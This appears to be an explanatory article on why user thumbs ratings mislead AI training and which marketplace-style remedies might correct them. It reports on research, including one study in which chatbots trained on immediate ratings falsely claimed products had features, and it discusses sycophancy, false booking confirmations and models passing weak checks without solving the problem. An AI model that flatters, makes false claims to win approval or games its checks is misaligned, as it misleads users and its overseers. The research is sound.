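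OpenAI says it aims for long-term user satisfaction without emotional dependency. Judging new versions partly by usage patterns is compatible with those aims if people return because the assistant is useful, but not if they return out of attachment. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic warn that training on short-term preferences may not serve users' long-term interests, though they add that some people may want to defer to an AI.

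Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because companies rarely publish how much weight each reward gets or which results decided a release, but they can test them indirectly by studying how finished models behave. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and had a language model score how strongly the answers sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less warm than the version that produced the most attachment in their trial.

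This trend doesn't show that companies were trying to increase engagement. Many users ask for friendlier assistants, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Training on ratings of single answers could also produce the trend, because people giving those ratings judge warmth when it is most appealing. The data end before the current models.

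## Which marketplace remedies carry over to model feedback

Neither thumbs ratings nor return visits reliably show whether an assistant helped. Marketplaces have long had a similar problem and have tried several remedies that AI developers could copy. But each remedy corrects a particular bias that thumbs ratings may not have, and better reviews don't always lead to better choices. In Platform Papers, Fradkin warns that the number of reviews and their average rating aren't enough to judge whether a change to a review system helped the market.

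### Reweighting the ratings

If raters are unrepresentative, the obvious fix is to count some ratings more than others. Survey researchers have two standard ways to do this. Post-stratification sorts people or answers into groups, averages each group, and combines the averages in proportion to the groups' true sizes. Inverse-probability weighting counts each response as one divided by its chance of being given, so a rating from a group in which 5% respond counts as 20.

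Suppose an assistant gives 800 answers about coding and 200 about relationships. Users rate 5% of the coding answers and approve of 60% of those they rate. They rate 20% of the relationship answers and approve of 90% of those. Each subject gets 40 ratings, so raw approval is 75%. Post-stratification weights each subject by its share of all answers, which gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each coding rating as 20 and each relationship rating as 5, which also gives 66%.

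Both methods assume that within each subject, users are as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one. If unhappy coders rate more often than happy ones, the 60% figure is too low, and weighting by subject won't correct it.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much this matters in their simulation, in which 62.5% of answers were good. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and gave each its own response rate and bias towards complaints. Raw approval was 26%, and inverse-probability weighting by topic raised it only to 38%.

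Weighting by topic falls short because the clicks within a topic are as ambiguous as the clicks overall. Let q be the share of the topic's answers that are good, a the chance that a user rates a good answer, and b the chance that a user rates a bad one. If users rate honestly:

q / (1 − q) = (b / a) × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

The developer has only the two counts from which to work out q, a and b. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Each row below fits those counts exactly:

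| Bad answers rated, relative to good (b / a) | Good answers rated | Bad answers rated | Share of answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 3.0% | 3.0% | 33% |
| 2.5 times as often | 1.8% | 4.5% | 56% |
| 6 times as often | 1.3% | 8.0% | 75% |

Morandi and Viswanathan replaced the missing information with a loose assumption. Their best model started from the assumption that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, and it allowed both figures to vary by topic. It estimated quality at 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats of the simulation, the range always included the true value but was typically about 40 points wide.

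That is a big improvement on 26%, but the test conditions favored the correction. The simulator drew response rates for good answers from between 2% and 12%, and the assumed 7% is the exact midpoint of that range. When the simulated users had no tendency to complain, the corrected estimate was 12.5 points off, compared with 2.5 for raw approval.

A real developer would also need to know b / a for its own users. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all answers are good and using the observed ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as the estimate of b / a. With that estimate, the equation above gives a quality of 50% whatever the counts. They argue that their assumptions are loose enough to absorb the error if true quality is between 30% and 70%, which they consider wider than the realistic range for a commercial product. But the real deployment they cite had an estimated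 quality of 83%.

A random sample of answers judged by people is a safer source of outside information. If 62.5% of answers are good, judging 400 of them would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, far more precisely than the corrected thumbs do. The sample would also show which kinds of answers users tend to rate, and the developer could then use the much larger number of thumbs to compare topics.

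Reweighting corrects for differences between users who rate and users who don't, but it doesn't help when users approve of bad answers. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up only to answers that GPT-4 had scored as good. Real users may also give one to a false reassurance. If 80% of the people who received it would approve, perfect weights would recover that 80% approval rate but wouldn't show that the reassurance was false.

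### Independent commissioning

Reviewers inflated their ratings when sellers gave them products, even with disclaimers, but Vine reviews, which Amazon arranges, showed no inflation. Park, Shin and Xie conclude that marketplaces should arrange incentivized reviews themselves. They argue that sellers would still have a reason to supply free products, because more reviews help sales even if the ratings are no higher.

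For assistants, the equivalent would be a panel of raters hired by an outside body that gains nothing from a high score. The body would choose who rates which answers, hide the model's name, and pay the same for any verdict. It would also have to ignore past verdicts when offering future work. Amazon's reviewers had learned that sellers approached people who had been positive before, and a rater who hopes for another contract may likewise guess that favorable verdicts help to get one.

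None of the experiments on assistants described so far varied who paid the raters, so the evidence for this remedy comes from marketplaces, where it is mixed. Airbnb's coupon brought in more critical reviews, but guests did not have better stays.

Having a neutral party pay the raters also can't remove a sincere preference for agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers had nothing to gain from a high score and everyone gave a rating, yet people still preferred the chatbot that took their side. A panel that rates answers to other people's questions might do better, since its members are less likely to share the asker's misconception or to need comfort about the asker's quarrel. But they also know less about the asker's situation, such as whether the advice fixed the printer.

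### Verification

Amazon's "verified purchase" tag, introduced in September 2009, makes it harder to review a product without buying it. It doesn't prove that the opinion is honest, because sellers can recruit buyers through Facebook groups and refund them in exchange for good reviews.

An AI developer has little need for such a tag, because the thumbs buttons sit under an answer the user has just received. It is more useful to check whether the answer worked, by running the code, looking up the booking or reading the cited source. In the simulated booking service that Williams and colleagues built, checking the booking tool's error message would have exposed every false confirmation, even when the user was pleased.

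Suppose a coding assistant gives 100 answers, and 70 of them work. Users like 90% of the working answers. They also like 50% of the broken ones because they haven't found the bugs yet. If users click thumbs-up on every answer they like, the assistant gets 78 thumbs-up, including 15 for broken code. Discarding the thumbs-up for code that fails a test would remove all 15, provided the test catches every bug.

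Cursor and OpenAI already use checks of this kind, but a model trained to pass a weak check may learn to pass it without solving the user's problem. The developer therefore needs some checks that aren't used in training.

The larger limitation is that developers can't test much of what an assistant says, such as relationship advice, the way they can run code. If a developer verified only the coding answers and kept using raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the rest, the subjects most open to flattery would have no protection against it.

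### Ratings after the outcome

Someone who reviews a blender has usually used it, but users mostly give thumbs ratings before they have acted on the answer. Their ratings therefore depend on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, so a set is worth +1 to them if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If they think there's a 50% chance that a set has 8K, the expected value of buying it is zero. A chatbot that confidently says the set has 8K might raise that belief to 90%, and the expected value to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The shopper is happier with the conversation, but if the claim is false, the purchase is still worth −1. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false claim, which training on ratings given after delivery would penalize.

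*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of training on small Llama models that advised shoppers. Each shopper had one requirement and chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger Llama model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, either straight after the chat or after it was told whether the chosen product met the requirement.

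Training on immediate judgements raised the simulated shoppers' satisfaction, but the value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on the later judgements, both satisfaction and value rose.

Then 200 people shopped with the help of one chatbot or the other. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored zero.

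| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have appeared equal in an A/B test that used only the first row. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no detectable relationship with the value of what they bought.

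The effects also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on later ratings scored 0.667. These differences are small, but the training data contained only shopping conversations.

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can work on a model, though the setting suited the remedy unusually well. Whether a television has 8K is a clear-cut fact, and the shopper learns it at once. The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbot's replies to the 200 people were written in advance. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so the later ratings might not show that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The café owner has the reverse problem, since someone who heeds a warning and never opens the café can't confirm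 that it would have failed.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, and the simulations needn't be perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues show that keeping the simulator independent of the chatbot's claims matters most, because exaggeration then isn't rewarded. However, a simulator good enough for television purchases may be useless for predicting whether a couple should separate.

Asking real users later brings back selection bias, since many would ignore an email about last month's advice. It also fails to detect false claims that users still believe after acting on them.

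### Shielded ratings

Until 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so a host who wrote first could hope for a kind review in return, and a guest with a complaint had to worry about the host's reply. Airbnb then tried hiding both reviews until both were submitted, or until two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

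*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a randomized experiment on the change, in which hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and returned favours. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious to read what the other party had written. According to the appendix to Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), guests were 39% more likely to write a review within a day once the host had submitted one.

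The new system lowered the average rating guests gave by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020, *Tit for Tat?*). The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. One-star reviews by guests became 31% less common, presumably because guests could no longer retaliate against hosts who had criticized them. There was no sign in the experiment that the new system helped guests avoid bad hosts.

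Thumbs ratings already have much of this protection because they are private. Evidence from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, suggests that privacy matters on its own. Holtz and Fradkin note that by 2014 more than 80% of its public ratings were at least 4.75 out of 5, because clients felt bad about harming a freelancer's prospects. Private feedback on the site did not rise in the same way.

The conversation itself can still influence the rating. A developer could ask for the rating on a separate page, in neutral language, and explain that the assistant won't see it. Fewer people might then click approval as a friendly goodbye. This would also stop an assistant from asking for a thumbs-up or timing a compliment just before the request. Hiding reviews on Airbnb had only a slight effect, even though guests had a real reason to fear being honest, so the gain for assistants may be slight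 too.

Shielding, such as asking for the rating on a separate page, can't help if the answer has changed what the user believes. If an answer has convinced someone that their café will succeed, they will still believe it when they rate the answer.

### Learning from edits

Taobao got more informative reviews by paying buyers for detail. Developers can get detailed feedback without paying, because users often correct an assistant's work. Unlike a thumbs-down, an edit shows what the answer should have been. Users also make edits for their own benefit, so developers don't have to depend on the few people who choose to rate answers.

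*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose coding tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The system records the code just before and just after the cursor and tracks changes to the text between them. When the programmer moves elsewhere, the system treats whatever is then between them as the right answer. Another language model shortens this to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove broken code, passwords and personal information.

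The team trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new one's, so the model had learned more than one company's habits.

The system also learned from cases where the programmer wrote nothing, which taught it when not to suggest code. Too many of these cases made it suggest code too rarely, and the best mixture at this scale had one for every ten examples with code. A developer who trains on edits therefore still has to decide how much to infer when a user does nothing.

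The five-month rise may partly reflect other improvements to the tool, and accepted code isn't necessarily correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a quick workaround. The method relies on users who are responsible for the result and can recognize a mistake.

That describes a programmer better than someone in distress. Sharma and colleagues treated it as a warning sign when people sent Claude's drafts of intimate messages unchanged. A system that learned from edits would count each of those drafts as a perfect answer.

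### Learning from comments

A written comment can separate complaints that a thumbs-down combines. "Correct, but rude" and "friendly, but wrong" need opposite changes, and a developer who could tell them apart might fix the tone of the first answer without rewarding the error in the second.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on comments without first turning them into scores. Given a question and a comment, the model learned to write the answer that had received that comment. The researchers then gave it new questions with a favourable comment, so that it would write answers likely to earn one. They collected comments on these answers and repeated the process.

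On five sets of maths problems, the model's average score rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that uses scores. The model had evidently learned what the comments meant, since after the first stage of training it solved 68.5% of the problems in one set when given a glowing comment and 17.1% when given a scathing one.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments, some in the style of an expert reviewer and others in the style of an ordinary user. Training on the user-style comments gave scores 2.5 points lower than training on the expert-style ones, but still well above the starting point. Real users may be less helpful than a language model imitating them, especially if they can't do the maths.

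Comments also don't remove the incentive to flatter. In theory, asking for an answer that earns praise changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that the answer earns praise

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and users praise 20% of the frank answers and 40% of the flattering ones. One round of training on the praised answers raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. Luo and colleagues saw a similar feedback loop with length. When the requested comments praised concise answers, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so they removed comments about length.

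Comments are therefore most useful if the developer uses their contents selectively. For example, it could train on remarks about tone and send every remark about accuracy to someone who can check it.

### Ratings as an alarm

The remedies so far try to make ratings good enough to train on. A developer could instead use complaints only as bug reports, to decide which conversations to investigate. Marketplaces already use ratings this way. Holtz and Fradkin point out that a platform can use them to find and help participants who are struggling, or to remove bad ones.

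*Reading Between the Lines* proposes a similar use for the tone of developers' prompts at Google. In a small sample, people agreed with the language model's negative labels 85% of the time. About 70 turns were extremely negative, few enough for one engineer to read. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so unusual length could be a second warning sign, although a company that treated length as a sign of success would have counted these conversations as successes.

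An automatic alarm can also flag weak topics. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest flagging any topic whose estimated quality is below 70%, as long as the plausible range is less than 10 points wide. But their best model's range for overall quality was several times wider than that, so the rule would probably flag very little. Their simpler models gave narrow ranges, but those ranges were wrong. Sending doubtful topics to human readers would be more useful than waiting for the range to narrow.

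People don't complain about what they enjoy, so an alarm based on thumbs-down ratings would be a poor way to detect flattery. It might well not have gone off during OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update. A lack of complaints should therefore never count as evidence that a version is safe. If the developer starts choosing whichever version sets off the fewest alarms, it is optimizing for ratings again and will end up with a more flattering assistant.

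### Ratings as a constraint

A developer can also require approval to stay above a minimum and then choose between versions on other grounds. Suppose it has three candidates:

| Version | Accurate answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 74% |
| B | 86% | 80% |
| C | 75% | 86% |

Maximizing approval would select C, while requiring at least 78% approval and then maximizing accuracy would select B. The minimum rules out an assistant that people find unpleasant, but a version that already meets it gains no advantage from more flattery.

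This approach needs a trustworthy measure of accuracy and a sensible minimum. With a minimum of 85%, the developer would still end up with C. The Steam results suggest that the developer would also have to reset the minimum whenever it changed how it asks for ratings. The argument for a constraint is based on how optimization magnifies a bias, and it still needs to be tested directly on an assistant.

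The table below matches each bias to its most promising remedy.

| Bias | Remedy | Evidence from marketplaces | Evidence from assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate some topics more than others | Weight by topic | Standard method in surveys | Works in simulation if good and bad answers are rated equally often |
| Users rate bad answers more than good ones, or the reverse | Weight using outside knowledge of who clicks | eBay's count of silent buyers worked where most people rated | Simulation only, with wide margins of error |
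| Raters try to please whoever pays them | Independent commissioning | Good evidence of less inflation, little sign of better choices | No direct test |
| Users can't tell whether the answer is right | Check whether the task succeeded | Weak, since a purchase tag checks something else | In use for code and facts, no help with personal advice |
| The answer raises false hopes | Ratings after the outcome | Buyers usually review after use | Good in one shopping experiment with simulated training |
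| Raters are polite or fear a reply | Shielded ratings | Strong evidence of a small effect | No direct test |
| Few users click | Learn from edits | No close equivalent | Large gains in one coding tool |
| A click gives no reason | Learn from comments | Taobao's rebates produced more detail | Promising with simulated comments on maths |
| Training exaggerates whatever ratings reward | Use ratings only as an alarm or a constraint | Platforms use ratings to find bad participants | Alarms find many more cases than thumbs, constraints lack a direct test |
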